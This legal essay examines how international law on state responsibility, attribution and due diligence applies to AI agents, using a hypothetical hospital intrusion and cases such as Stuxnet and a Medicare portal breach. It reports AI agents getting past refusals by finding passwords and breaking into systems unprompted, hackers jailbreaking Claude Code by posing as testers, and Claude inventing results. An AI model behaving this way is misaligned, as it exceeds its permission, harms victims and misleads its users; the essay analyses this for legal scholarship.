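The International Court of Justice's nuclear weapons opinion does not settle this question. Some states argued that a state is free to act unless someone can point to a prohibition. The Court considered the burden of proof unimportant in that case because the nuclear powers accepted, or did not dispute, that humanitarian law restricted them.

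Other governments have been less cautious than Israel. In remarks published in 2025, Richard Visek, a senior US State Department lawyer, said that all of international law, including customary law, applies to what states do in cyberspace as it does elsewhere. In *Israel's cautious perspective on international law in cyberspace*, Michael Schmitt, who led the Tallinn Manuals project, nonetheless commended Israel for giving rules of interpretation a central place.

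The Israeli objection seems right about detailed rules that depend on physical features, such as a coastline or a ship, but it is much weaker against basic prohibitions. Schöndorf accepts that the customary ban on force covers cyber operations, and gives the example of hacking a railway's controls so that trains collide.

A government that took the same approach to AI agents could argue that customary rules grew out of decisions by officials, soldiers and spies, and that states have not yet accepted them for a machine that acts unprompted. It could claim that no customary rule covers AI agents until enough state practice builds up. If existing law applies by default, the government would instead have to show that states had made an exception for agents, which they have not done.

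### The law of the horse

American lawyers had a similar argument about domestic law in the 1990s. In 1996 Frank Easterbrook, a federal appeals judge, told a conference that cyberspace law made no more sense as a subject than "the law of the horse". He argued that a student would learn more from studying contract, property and negligence than from collecting the many cases about people who sell horses, race them or get kicked by them. In a passage that Akande and colleagues quote, he added that lawyers knew little about cyberspace, and that what they did know would be out of date in five years, if not five months.

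Lawrence Lessig, then a law professor at Harvard, replied in 1999 that cyberspace could teach lawyers something about law in general. One example was the sale of pornography to children. A shopkeeper can usually see that a customer is a child, so a simple ban on such sales works tolerably well. The same ban applied online, but it achieved much less because website operators at that time could not see their customers. The ban had relied on sellers being able to recognise children, which no one had needed to write down. Software could restore that ability, for instance by requiring proof of age. Lessig argued more broadly that the design of software regulates behaviour alongside law.

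Easterbrook and Lessig can both be right. General rules may apply to a new technology, as Easterbrook argued, and still work badly because a condition they depended on no longer holds.

Horses are also a weaker example for Easterbrook than they seem, because the common law, the judge-made law of England and the countries that inherited it, has had special rules for animals for centuries. One imposes strict liability for livestock that stray onto a neighbour's land, so the owner is liable even after taking reasonable care. Judges presumably saw that animals need a different rule from carts because animals can get through a fence by themselves.

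### Applying the argument to AI agents

Talita Dias, one of the three lawyers who wrote *Drawing the Cyber Baseline*, now works at the non-profit Partnership on AI. In 2025 Dias extended the argument to AI agents in a policy brief for Partnership on AI, *AI Agents & Global Governance*, and an essay in Just Security, *Governing AI Agents Globally*. Dias argues that governments already have much of what they need in international law, voluntary norms and existing ways of holding states to account, although none of these were designed for AI.

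It follows directly from the rules on cyber operations that a state may not use an AI agent to cause physical harm in another country or interfere in its elections, just as it may not use hackers. Dias also thinks that international law protects agents that provide public services such as healthcare, and that it arguably requires states to take care over agents that companies develop on their territory. The UN's voluntary norms apply to agents acting online because these agents are part of the information and communications technology environment that the norms cover. Human rights treaties require governments to respect people's rights when using agents and to protect people from harm that others' agents might cause. UN principles give companies a responsibility to respect human rights, but no international body can enforce it.

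An earlier essay, Just Security's *AI Governance in the Age of Uncertainty*, makes a similar argument about AI in general. It uses the term "evolutionary interpretation" for reading old rules in light of new social conditions, and warns that states negotiating an AI treaty might weaken existing standards to reach consensus.

Dias concedes that international law has no central enforcement body and that political divisions often paralyse the UN Security Council. The policy brief adds that it is unclear who is liable for what agents do, and that countries' domestic rules conflict. Dias also accepts that an agent's actions are not directly attributable to a state, and that a state usually answers for harm it could have foreseen, while an agent may be unpredictable.

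Of these concessions, foreseeability and attribution matter more than weak enforcement because they can determine whether a state broke the law at all. If a state is responsible only for foreseeable harm, and no one could have foreseen what the agent did, the state may not have broken the law. Weak enforcement is a problem for nearly every rule of international law, and people don't usually conclude from it that the rules don't apply.

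Antonio Coco, another of the three, makes a related concession about military AI in the Lieber Institute's *Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (2025). Coco reports a consensus among states that existing law governs these systems, but says that technological neutrality "does not, by itself, resolve" the problems autonomous machines cause. States had been negotiating a text on autonomous weapons, and its May 2025 draft makes clear that humanitarian law imposes duties on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, but not on machines.

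Akande and colleagues wrote in 2022 that general rules apply to all technologies through which states and others conduct their activities. They also assumed that someone uses the technology as a tool. That fits a government that sends an agent to break into a ministry abroad, but it is much less clear that OpenAI was conducting its own activities through agents that attacked Hugging Face without its knowledge.

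### The same intrusion in three versions

Suppose Ana, a consultant, wants to know the average waiting time at a foreign hospital. The hospital's website blocks her request for an internal page. She finds an administrator's password in a poorly protected backup file, logs in and copies the figures, along with thousands of patient records. Her downloads overload the server, and patients cannot book appointments for six hours.

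In another version, Ana writes a script that looks for the backup file, extracts the password, logs in and copies everything. She starts it and goes to bed. In a third version, she asks an AI agent to find the waiting time in published sources and goes to bed. The website blocks the agent's request, so the agent finds the password, logs in and copies everything. The hospital and its patients suffer the same harm in all three versions.

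| | Ana herself | Ana's script | Ana's agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the hospital lose control of patient records? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Would it have happened without Ana? | No | No | No |
| Who chose to use the password? | Ana | Ana, when she wrote the script | The agent |
| Did Ana intend to enter the closed system? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Did Ana know that she lacked permission to enter? | Yes | Yes | She did not know about the entry |

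Rules about effects carry over easily. If a law requires a hospital to warn patients whenever an outsider copies their records, the hospital has to send the same letters in every version. If Ana has to pay for any damage her software causes, even if she was careful, it doesn't matter whether the software was a script or an agent. In Schöndorf's example of the trains, a state's operation that causes a collision does the same physical damage whether or not an official chose each step.

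But even rules about effects usually require some link between a person and the harm. International Law Blog's *Artificial Intelligence Causation and State Responsibility in Cyberspace* (2026) divides this link into factual and legal causation. Factual causation depends on whether the harm would have happened without the conduct, and Ana meets that test in every version. Legal causation depends on whether the connection is direct and foreseeable enough to justify holding someone responsible. Schöndorf's test for force has a similar element, because it covers operations "expected" to cause physical damage.

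Whether an agent's conduct was foreseeable depends on how precisely one describes it. Ana could hardly have predicted that her agent would find a password in a backup file. But a developer that has seen its agents work around refusals can foresee that one of them will eventually get into a system it shouldn't, even without knowing which system or how. Dias wrote in 2025, before the attack on Hugging Face and the Medicare intrusion. After those incidents, a large AI developer would find it much harder to call an unprompted break-in unforeseeable.

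Rules that depend on a state of mind are harder to apply. Nuclear weapons can destroy an entire population, but the International Court of Justice held in 1996 that the ban on genocide would be relevant to their use only if there was intent to destroy a group as such. Hacking offences also tend to require a guilty mind. For example, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US federal hacking statute, makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation to obtain information.

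Ana has that intent when she breaks in herself. She also has it when she uses the script, because she wrote the instruction to log in, even though she is asleep when the computer carries it out. When she uses the agent, she wants an answer from published sources and does not know that the agent has gone anywhere else.

Software could already cause accidents. If Ana had mistyped an address and her script had overloaded the wrong hospital's server, she would not have intended that either. But a faulty script does not normally respond to a refusal by searching for a password. Until recently, a court that saw someone get past a barrier in this way could safely assume that a person had decided to do it. Lawmakers could write hacking laws on the same assumption without stating it, much as they had once relied on shopkeepers seeing their customers. An AI agent can get past a barrier this way when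 no person involved has a guilty mind, so the act is no longer such good evidence of one.

Hacking offences apply to people and companies, not agents. The mental element therefore can't come from an agent's own record of its reasoning, such as the remarks about authorisation that agents made during the Hugging Face attack. That record may help to prove that the operator was careless, by showing what they would have learned from reading it, but not that they knew at the time. A prosecutor could also look at the decision to run the agent. If Ana had known that it often broke into systems when a website refused its requests, and had used it anyway, the prosecutor could call her reckless. Where recklessness is enough for an offence, the law would still depend on a person's decision, in this case the earlier decision to run the agent.

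Authorisation raises a further problem because two permissions are involved. The hospital decides who may enter its system, and Ana decides what the agent may do for her. When Ana breaks in herself, only the hospital's permission matters. When the agent breaks in, the hospital has not allowed the entry, but Ana has not asked for it either. The hospital did not authorise the entry in any version, so a rule that required only that would easily cover the agent. If the rule also requires someone to have known of the refusal and gone ahead, it may apply to no one in the agent's case.

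## When is a state responsible for a cyber operation or an AI agent?

When one state accuses another of a cyber operation, the first legal problem is usually whether the operation was the accused state's act. A state is an abstract entity that can act only through human beings, as Milanovic (2020) explains, and attribution is the step by which the law treats some of those people's conduct as the state's.

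A state is responsible for an act only if the act is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. A state is therefore not responsible for an operation that breaches none of its obligations, even if its army openly admits to carrying it out. It is also not responsible for a criminal gang's acts that are not attributable to it, however much damage they do.

### Three meanings of attribution

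*The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (Chen, Coco and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by Chinese and European lawyers, distinguishes technical, political and legal attribution.

Technical attribution means finding out who carried out an attack and how they got in. Investigators examine the malicious code, the servers and the attacker's methods, and might trace the attack to a programmer called Lena. Their evidence comes mostly from digital forensics and intelligence, and it may link her to the attack only through a chain of inferences.

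Political attribution happens when the port's government publicly blames Lena's government. It requires no particular proof. Officials usually signal their confidence with phrases like "highly likely", and no state that has published its views on the law accepts a legal duty to disclose the evidence. Russia has said that governments should not publicly blame a state without supplying technical evidence, but Chen and colleagues do not read even this as a claim about what the law requires.

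Legal attribution depends on Lena's connection to the state. If she is an army officer on duty, the accuser may need to prove little more than her identity. If she is a freelancer, the accuser also has to show that the state instructed, directed or controlled her.

The standard of proof depends on the setting. The International Court of Justice requires "fully conclusive" evidence for charges as grave as genocide, which is close to the standard in a criminal trial. Less serious claims may succeed on weaker evidence. Outside court, the European lawyers find no fixed standard, but warn that a state that retaliates against the wrong country may itself break the law. Their Chinese colleagues think there must be some minimum standard. Many scholars favour a sliding scale, with stronger proof needed for a harsher response.

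### The rules on whose acts count

In 2001 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed its Articles on State Responsibility. They are not a treaty, but governments and courts treat the rules on attribution as customary law. A UN compilation lists 163 cases that referred to the articles between 2001 and January 2016.

Article 4 covers state organs, the people and institutions that make up the state. They include ministries, courts, local councils, armies and intelligence agencies. A junior official counts as much as a minister. A state can't escape responsibility by leaving an organisation off its official list. If a supposedly private team depends completely on the state and acts as its instrument, the team legally counts as an organ too.

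Article 5 covers bodies outside the state that domestic law empowers to exercise governmental authority, such as a company that runs a prison. In cyberspace, such a body could be a security firm with a legal mandate to attack foreign networks, or an internet provider that the law requires to carry out surveillance. The state is responsible only for what the body does in its public role. For example, if a railway company has police powers, the state is responsible for its arrests but not for its ticket sales.

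Under article 7, a state is responsible even when an organ or an article 5 body exceeds its authority or disobeys instructions, as long as it acts in its official capacity. In the Caire case of 1929, Mexican soldiers tried to extort money from a Frenchman, took him to their barracks and later killed him. Mexico was responsible, even if the soldiers had defied orders, because they had used their uniforms and barracks. By the same logic, a state is responsible for a military hacker who shuts down a foreign power grid from an official system without permission, but not for an officer who steals credit card numbers purely for private gain.

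Under Article 8, a state is responsible for what private people do on its instructions, under its direction or under its control, and any one of the three is enough. Instructions are the simplest case, for example when a government asks volunteers to disable a particular website. Direction suggests continuing guidance, though courts have said little about it. Most of the disputes have been about control. Offering sympathy, shelter, money or hacking tools does not amount to any of the three. Article 7 does not apply here, so the state is not responsible for acts that clearly go beyond the volunteers' mission, though it is still responsible for unauthorised acts that were incidental to it.

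Article 11 makes a state responsible for private conduct that it acknowledges and adopts as its own. Praising the conduct is not enough. After students seized the US embassy in Tehran in 1979, Iran's leaders endorsed the occupation and kept it going, and the International Court of Justice treated it from then on as an act of Iran. The Tallinn Manual experts thought a state might adopt a cyber operation by deliberately using its own cyber forces to protect the attackers so that they could continue.

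Articles 9 and 10 cover rarer situations, in which private people take over public functions after the authorities collapse, or rebels become the government.

### How much control is enough?

In the 1980s the United States financed, trained and armed the contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's government. Nicaragua argued that the United States was therefore responsible for the contras' abuses against civilians. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice disagreed, because the contras could have committed the abuses without American control. The United States would have been responsible only if it had effective control, meaning that it directed or controlled the particular operations in which the abuses took place.

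The United States still lost much of the case because it had itself armed and trained the contras, which the judges found broke the rules on force and intervention. A state that supports hackers may likewise be responsible for that support without being responsible for everything the hackers do.

Judges at the UN's criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia adopted a looser test in 1999. Some of the charges against Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb, applied only if the war in Bosnia was international, so the judges had to decide whether the Bosnian Serb army had been fighting on behalf of Yugoslavia. They asked whether Yugoslavia had overall control of that army. A state has overall control of an organised armed group if it supports the group, for instance with money or training, and also helps organise or plan its activities. It does not need to have ordered each operation. For individuals and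 groups without much organisation, the tribunal kept the stricter requirement.

The International Court of Justice chose between the two tests in the *Bosnian Genocide* case of 2007. Bosnia had sued Serbia over several atrocities, including the murder of more than 7,000 men and boys at Srebrenica in 1995. The court accepted that overall control might be suitable for deciding whether a war is international, but rejected it for state responsibility because it would make states answer for acts too remote from their own. The judges applied effective control and found no proof that Serbia had directed the massacre, but they held Serbia responsible for failing to prevent the genocide and to punish those who committed it.

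The effective control test is now the majority view, and Brazil, Ireland, the Netherlands and Norway have endorsed it for cyber operations. A state has effective control only if it decides how the specific operation proceeds and can stop it. The Tallinn Manual gives the example of a state that hires a software company, supervises the writing of a malicious update and makes sure the update reaches the intended victims.

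Supporters of overall control object that the stricter test lets a government help hackers choose their targets and pay for their equipment, then avoid responsibility by staying out of the details. This is a serious weakness, but overall control would not cover most hackers either, because the judges in Tadić's case developed it for organised armed groups, and many hacker groups are loose networks without a command structure. Chen and colleagues think state practice could eventually make overall control a special rule for cyberspace but has not yet done so.

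### What Stuxnet showed about proof

Stuxnet, a malicious program discovered in 2010, is among the best-documented cyber operations. It infected computers at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, changed the speed of the centrifuges and is thought to have damaged about 1,000 of them. It was an early autonomous weapon in the limited sense that it ran without live instructions. The computers were not on a network, so Stuxnet's makers built everything it needed into its code.

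Samuli Haataja, an Australian law lecturer, discusses Stuxnet in a chapter of *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law* (Liivoja and Väljataga, 2021). The program avoided security software and made the infected computers appear to be working normally, so the plant's operators had no reason to suspect sabotage. Researchers later took the code apart and explained in detail what it did, but they could not prove from the code alone who had ordered it. In 2012 the New York Times reported that the United States and Israel were responsible. One researcher has suggested that teams from several organisations built separate parts of the program, possibly without knowing what the whole was for.

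If the newspaper was right, the law on attribution is easy to apply. Intelligence agencies are state organs, and any outside programmers who wrote parts to order were acting on a state's instructions, even though they did not know the target. Yet fifteen years after the discovery, Chen and colleagues still treat the attribution as unproved. Officials' comments to reporters do not satisfy article 11, which requires a clear and explicit statement from the highest level of government.

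Other attackers leave false trails, for example by making an operation appear to come from another country. The UN experts therefore wrote in 2015 that tracing an operation to a state's territory or equipment may not be enough to attribute it to that state. Some writers want to reverse the burden of proof, so that the state where the trail ends must show it was not responsible. That state may well have better access to the evidence, but Chen and colleagues do not find this rule in existing law. Such a rule would also reward attackers who are good at framing another state.

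A government that knows who attacked it may be unable to prove this in public, because its best evidence may come from its own spying and publishing that evidence could reveal how the spies got in. The spying may also have been unlawful. In the Corfu Channel case, Britain had swept Albanian waters for mines without permission, and the judges condemned the sweep but used the evidence it produced. The Chinese lawyers in the joint study would not allow a state to base a public accusation on unlawfully obtained evidence, while the Europeans would allow it but hold the state responsible for how it got the evidence.

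### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic faced both technical and political attribution when it found hackers using its products. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September and disclosed in November. The company attributed the operation to a group it called GTG-1002, which it described as Chinese and state-sponsored. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

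The hackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They told it that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences, and they split the attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Instances of Claude then searched for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tested stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by its value to intelligence officers.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. Humans chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to attack, using stolen credentials and deciding which data to take. In one example, Claude worked for between one and four hours, while a human spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings. Claude sometimes invented results or presented public information as a discovery, so the humans had to check its work.

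Anthropic supported its estimate of the AI's share by reporting that the accounts sent thousands of requests, at times several per second, which is faster than any person could type. It published no comparable evidence for the link to China. According to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025), a trade-press account, the company had "high confidence" in that link. It may have had good reasons that it could not reveal, but outsiders cannot check them.

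The phrase "state-sponsored" also does not settle whether China is legally responsible. If the hackers were Chinese intelligence officers, article 4 would apply. If they were contractors, the answer would depend on their legal mandate or instructions. If the government had only given them money, the campaign would not be attributable to China. How much of the work the AI did makes no difference to China's responsibility, because people selected the victims and authorised the break-ins.

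### Three agents, three results

Suppose an army's cyber unit orders an agent to copy shipping schedules from a foreign navy's supply server, and the agent does exactly that. The operation is attributable to the state under article 4 because the unit is a state organ and its officers chose the target and launched the agent. Whether copying the schedules breaks international law is a separate question. Agents that depart from their instructions are a better test of the rules.

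Now suppose the server refuses the agent's request. The officers have told the agent to stay within the navy's network, but it breaks into a hospital in a third country, uses the hospital's connection to reach the server and crashes the hospital's systems on the way. Article 7 deals with conduct that exceeds instructions, but its drafters had disobedient officials and institutions in mind. Here the officers obeyed their orders, and only the agent departed from them.

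Haataja avoids this problem by looking at what the officers did. They used the agent in their official capacity, so its unexpected effects are attributable to the state too. The state's lack of intent matters only if the rule it is accused of breaking requires intent. This differs greatly from hacking offences, where Ana's state of mind could decide the case.

Boutin's *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* reaches the same result but applies a stricter test, arguing that attribution requires human conduct that helped to cause the breach. An operator who has seconds to approve an AI system's recommendation may have no real influence over the outcome. In that case, the relevant conduct is the decision by commanders or officials to use the system and set its limits. Boutin adds that a state can break the law earlier, for instance by acquiring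 a military AI system without checking that it can comply with humanitarian law.

On either approach, the army's state is responsible for what happened to the hospital. Its better argument would be that it did not breach the particular rule. Marques, a researcher in law and cybersecurity, says that a state that deploys AI in cyber operations takes on responsibility for the reasonably foreseeable consequences. Since the break-ins of 2026, it is as hard for a state as for an AI developer to argue that nobody could have foreseen the route through the hospital.

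An officer could also misuse the agent. Haataja imagines an official who alters Stuxnet to attack a competitor of the official's family business. Strictly, that could be a private act. But if the attack came through servers the victim knew belonged to a foreign intelligence service, it would look official, and the state would find it hard to deny responsibility.

The result changes when a private group runs the agent. Suppose a government gives some patriotic hackers money and says it would welcome trouble for a rival's energy industry. The hackers subscribe to a commercial agent and tell it to find a way into several energy companies. The agent breaks into one and shuts down its billing system.

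The hackers are not a state organ and have no public authority. The government gave no instructions for this operation and did not control it, so article 8 does not apply. The overall control test would probably give the same result, since the government has paid the hackers but not helped to plan or coordinate what they do. Praising the attack later would not make it the government's own act. The government may still have broken the law by funding the hackers, as the United States did by arming the contras.

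The attack would be attributable to the state, however, if an intelligence officer had told the hackers to shut down that company's billing system, even if the agent had chosen every technical step. If the agent's code had then spread to a company in another country, the state would probably be responsible for that too, because the damage was incidental to the mission. If the hackers had also used the agent to demand a ransom for themselves, the state would not be responsible for the ransom demand.

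### Is an agent only a tool?

These results depend on treating the agent as a tool and looking for the person behind it. Chen and colleagues warn that automated systems can obscure the human involvement that state responsibility traditionally depends on. Article 8 covers "a person or group of persons", and an AI agent is neither. If an agent can make its own decisions, a lawyer might wonder whether it counts as a private actor that a state can instruct or control.

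Haataja thinks the existing rules could accommodate this. The official commentary on article 8 also uses the word "entities", as does the text of articles 4 and 5. Haataja argues that even if a country gave software some form of legal personality, the humans who created and programmed it would provide the link to the state. Boutin considers a similar reading of article 8 for highly autonomous future systems, but calls it problematic because it implies that AI systems are independent agents, and would rather preserve the role of humans.

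A more practical reason to resist this reading is that it could help the state avoid responsibility. A state is responsible for its officers even when they disobey, but not for private actors who go clearly beyond their instructions. If the army's agent counted as a separate actor under article 8, the state could argue that the agent had gone beyond its instructions by attacking the hospital. Treating the agent as a tool rules out that argument. Calling it an organ of the state would have much the same effect, but is unnecessary because the officers' conduct already makes the state responsible.

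Haataja takes the tool argument too far by claiming that, because software can only do what its programming allows, it cannot act contrary to its instructions. The chapter's main example of unpredictable software is Mayhem, which won a US government hacking contest in 2016. Mayhem's choices about which flaws to repair often surprised its developers, but it was choosing among techniques they had given it. A modern agent, by contrast, acquires most of its behaviour through training, and no one writes down the steps it may take. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running on OpenAI's software as built, but they were not doing what anyone at OpenAI had asked.

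This matters little when the user is a state organ, because the state answers for its officers' decision to run the agent, but it matters more when the user is a private group. Haataja argues that a state keeps effective control of an autonomous operation if it controlled the group when the group programmed and launched the software. But when hackers rent a commercial agent, neither they nor the state supporting them programmed it. If the agent attacks a target that neither chose, it is hard to say that the state controlled the attack. A court could still ask whether the attack was incidental to a mission the state had directed. The articles provide that test for human helpers, but no court has yet applied it to an agent.

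### Gaps in the rules and gaps in the evidence

The existing rules cover the army's agent, whether or not it follows orders. If the hospital's government cannot prove whose agent it was, that is a problem of evidence. Stuxnet raises the same problem, as does any secret message from an intelligence officer to a group of hackers.

Agents could make this evidence harder to find. Under US intelligence guidance on attribution, analysts look at an attacker's habits, infrastructure and intent. Hackers who use the same commercial agent may share many habits, and GTG-1002 relied mostly on freely available security tools instead of its own malware. Intent is also harder to infer if the agent picked the victim. If a government told hackers to enter one network and their agent then attacked another, the government might claim that the hackers had lost control of the agent. The victim would struggle to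 disprove this without the agent's logs. On the other hand, a commercial agent leaves records with the company that runs it. Anthropic could see the hackers' instructions to Claude, which is far more evidence than most victims of operations like Stuxnet get.

The effective control test is a problem with the rules because it lets a government encourage hackers and supply them with agents without being responsible for their attacks, even if all the facts are known. The judges accepted this to keep states from answering for other people's decisions. That was easier to defend when a large-scale attack required many skilled people. A few people with commercial agents can now do much of that work, so the same distant support from a state can lead to more damage.

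The rules also lack an agreed standard of proof outside court, but this gap is older than AI agents and affects every kind of cyber operation. The articles are clearer about agents that private companies run with no state behind them. They do not make the Medicare intrusion an act of the United States, however complete the evidence is.

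## What does a state owe when a private company's agent breaks in abroad?

A state that is not responsible for a private company's act may still be responsible for failing to stop it. Suppose a gang posts letter bombs to a neighbouring country, and the local police know and do nothing. The state is responsible for the police's inaction, though not for the bombing itself. The duty of due diligence covers this kind of failure. It is the most promising rule for Australia in the Medicare case, because it can apply even if nobody in the US government directed or wanted the intrusion.

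### The mines in the Corfu Channel

In October 1946, mines in Albanian waters damaged two British warships and killed more than 40 sailors. Britain could not prove who had laid the mines, but in 1949 the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible. The judges concluded that Albania, which had kept a close watch on the channel, must have known about the mines and could have warned the ships, but did not try.

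The judges added that controlling a territory does not prove that a state knew what was happening there. But a foreign victim may rely more heavily on circumstantial evidence, because it cannot easily investigate in that territory. The judges ordered Albania to pay about £844,000, a debt it did not settle until the 1990s.

CCDCOE, the NATO centre that commissioned the Tallinn Manuals, also collects governments' legal positions. Its *Due diligence* shows how those governments would apply the Corfu Channel case to cyber operations. A victim has to establish that the state knew about the operation, that the operation was contrary to the victim's rights, that the state had the capacity to act, and that it failed to take reasonable measures.

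Most governments that accept the duty say it applies even if a state didn't know about the attack but should have. Norway thinks this is easier to show if the attackers used well-known malware that is simple to detect. The African Union would consider the information, technical skill and money available to the state.

The second element is harder to apply to a company. The operation must be contrary to a right of the victim state, such as its sovereignty. But sovereignty is a right that states hold against other states, so strictly speaking a private company cannot violate it. The Dutch government avoids this problem by treating it as irrelevant whether a state or a private actor carried out the operation. The Tallinn Manual experts also require "serious adverse consequences". Denmark excludes inconveniences and minor disruptions, and the Netherlands says the consequences need not be physical.

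Other governments have chosen wording that fits this case less well. Australia said in 2020 that a state should act if it is aware of an "internationally wrongful act" coming from its territory. That phrase normally means a breach by a state. Read literally, it would not cover an agent with no state behind it, so a US lawyer could quote Australia's own statement against it. But the statement also says, more broadly, that states must ensure that activities on their territory "are not used to harm other States", and Australia would want to rely on that sentence.

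A state's capacity matters because poor countries are meant to be able to meet the duty. Canada would not expect a state with limited technical capabilities to respond to an operation it had failed to detect, but it would expect a response once the state found out.

A state can meet its duty to take reasonable measures even if those measures fail. Austria gives the example of a state that knows a criminal group on its territory is attacking foreign governments. The group encrypts the files of another country's foreign ministry and demands a ransom. The victim traces the attack and reports it to the state, which refuses to investigate. By refusing, the state breaks the law. If it had investigated properly, it would presumably have done nothing wrong, even if the criminals had escaped.

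### The smelter at Trail

*Cyber due diligence in international law* (Dias and Coco, 2022) separates the Corfu Channel duty from a duty to prevent significant cross-border harm. The second duty goes back to a dispute over a smelter at Trail, British Columbia, whose fumes damaged crops and trees across the border in Washington state in the 1920s and 1930s. A private company owned the smelter, but Canada agreed to arbitrate. The tribunal awarded the United States $78,000, on top of the $350,000 Canada had agreed to pay for earlier damage. In 1941 it declared that no state may permit the use of its territory to cause injury by fumes in another state, if the injury is serious and the evidence is clear and convincing. It also imposed emission controls on the smelter.

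Trail is in some ways a better precedent for AI agents than the minefield. Whoever laid the mines meant to sink ships, whereas the smelter was a lawful business whose owners had no wish to damage American farms. The smelter's harm was a by-product of ordinary work, as was the harm OpenAI's model caused while searching for figures on skin medicines.

But nearly all the practice since then has concerned pollution and other physical dangers. The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on preventing cross-border harm cover only harm caused through an activity's "physical consequences". Costa Rica argues that the duty also covers non-physical harm, including harm caused through computers, and cites online incitement and disinformation as examples. Few governments have said this so clearly, so applying the Trail duty to stolen files is a contested extension of it.

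### Is the duty binding in cyberspace?

Akande and colleagues report that Argentina, Israel and the United Kingdom have rejected a binding duty of due diligence for cyber operations, and that New Zealand has seriously questioned it. The United Kingdom relies on the UN's description of due diligence as a voluntary norm. New Zealand said in 2020 that it was "not yet convinced" of such a duty, and that any duty should apply only when a state actually knows of the activity.

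Israel gives a more substantial reason. It accepts that due diligence is useful in environmental law, where a government can typically control or at least oversee the harmful activity, for instance by regulating a polluting power plant. Cyberspace, by contrast, is mostly private and decentralised. Emergency response teams in different countries exchange information and help one another voluntarily, but Israel finds no wider practice that states regard as legally required.

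By contrast, CCDCOE lists France, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and Switzerland among the states that have accepted the duty, and the African Union affirmed it for its members in 2024. They see it as a consequence of sovereignty, because a state that has the exclusive right to control its territory must also answer for how others use it. Estonia adds that without the duty, victims would be defenceless against attacks from abroad, especially when they cannot prove that a state was responsible. Norway and Japan also value the duty because it helps when attacks are hard to attribute.

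Israel is right to ask for state practice, since a rule doesn't become law just because it would be useful. But its distinction works much better for ordinary hacking than for the most capable AI agents. Any government would find it hard to oversee a teenager with a laptop, but a company that trains advanced models in large data centres, with known managers and a known address, is much more like the power plant. A government could accept Israel's reasoning and still conclude that due diligence applies to the big AI developers.

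None of the four doubters has clearly changed its position. *The Obligation Within the Obligation* (Okwori, 2026) still lists Israel and the United Kingdom among the states that treat the duty as voluntary, but this is weak evidence of their current views because it relies on CCDCOE's collection, whose newest statements date from 2024. The paper also lists Canada, but Canada says that agreeing to a voluntary norm doesn't rule out a binding one and that it is still studying the question. The visible movement among states has been towards acceptance. Estonia, for example, described due diligence partly as an "expectation" in 2019 and as an obligation under existing law in 2021.

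The United States' position matters most in the Medicare case. In 2021 it said that it had not identified the state practice and *opinio juris* needed to make due diligence a general obligation. It then said that a state notified of harmful activity coming from its territory "must take reasonable steps" to address it. It didn't explain whether "must" meant a legal duty, but Australia could at least hold the United States to that standard.

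### Did the United States owe Australia anything?

Lawyers began to discuss the case soon after Albanese announced it. EJIL: Talk!'s *Two nodes of interaction between AI and the obligation to respect state* (2026), by Tsvetelina van Benthem, lists the Medicare intrusion with several others, including one in which OpenAI's agents took over a German website and used it as a message board. Van Benthem observes that these incidents have so far involved companies, or companies and governments, but similar ones could soon affect relations between states. In the post's example, an AI system that a state uses to defend its networks attacks another country without the knowledge of the people who deployed it.

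That example concerns a state's own agent, and Van Benthem's analysis is about states' obligation to respect sovereignty, but the agent in the Medicare case belonged to a company. *Hostile acts without intent*, published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, notes that there is no suggestion that Washington or OpenAI ordered the intrusion. The due diligence rule could still make it a case between states.

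The United States clearly has jurisdiction over OpenAI. That is enough under the view of states such as Ireland, which extend the duty to people and companies a state can regulate. If the servers running the agent were in the United States, a purely territorial version of the duty would also apply. The US government also had more technical and financial capacity than almost any other. The argument therefore depends on what the government knew and the harm the agent caused.

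OpenAI did not notice the break-in until August, and there is no public sign that US officials knew before then. It would be hard to argue that they should have caught an intrusion that the company running the agent had missed. Stone cites a New York Times report that OpenAI employees had warned, months before the attack on Hugging Face, that the company was not monitoring its tests well enough, and that the warnings were ignored. This is damaging to OpenAI, but its employees' knowledge does not automatically count as the government's.

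The intrusion was over by the time OpenAI found it. The company found no evidence that the model had established ongoing access, according to the email that Information Age quotes. Canada's version of the duty covers only operations that are under way or about to happen, so it would not have applied. New Zealand's version would not have applied either, if such a duty exists at all.

Austria takes a wider view of the duty and says that a state which becomes aware of such an operation must at least inform the victim. On this view, if OpenAI had told the US government in mid-August, the US government would have had to warn Australia, probably weeks before OpenAI's email arrived. Italy also accepts due diligence as binding, but says that a state should share information with the victim and has no general obligation to do so. So Austria and Italy agree that the duty exists but would disagree about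 whether it allowed the month of silence.

### Is it enough to know about a general risk?

Australia's best argument would be that US officials knew agents could break into foreign systems, and did not need to know about this particular intrusion. The timing weakens that argument, because OpenAI did not publicly admit its part in the Hugging Face attack until 21 July, more than a month after the Medicare intrusion. There were earlier warnings in 2025, when Just Security published Dias's essay on agents causing harm across borders and, in November, Anthropic disclosed that hackers had used its agent for espionage. But people chose the targets in that campaign. In June 2026 a government could easily have known that agents were able to hack, but it would have been much harder to know that one would do so while looking up health statistics.

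Even with better timing, the law on general risks is uncertain. Albania knew about a minefield in a particular channel, not just that mines are dangerous. Norway finds no legal basis for a general obligation to prevent cyber operations. Ireland accepts a duty to prevent some of them, and gives the example of a state that is aware of an identifiable risk that people within its jurisdiction "intend" to carry out harmful activities. No one at OpenAI intended to enter the portal. Ireland's wording was written with hackers in mind and, like many hacking offences, it doesn't cover a break-in that no one intended, even though due diligence doesn't otherwise depend on anyone's intent.

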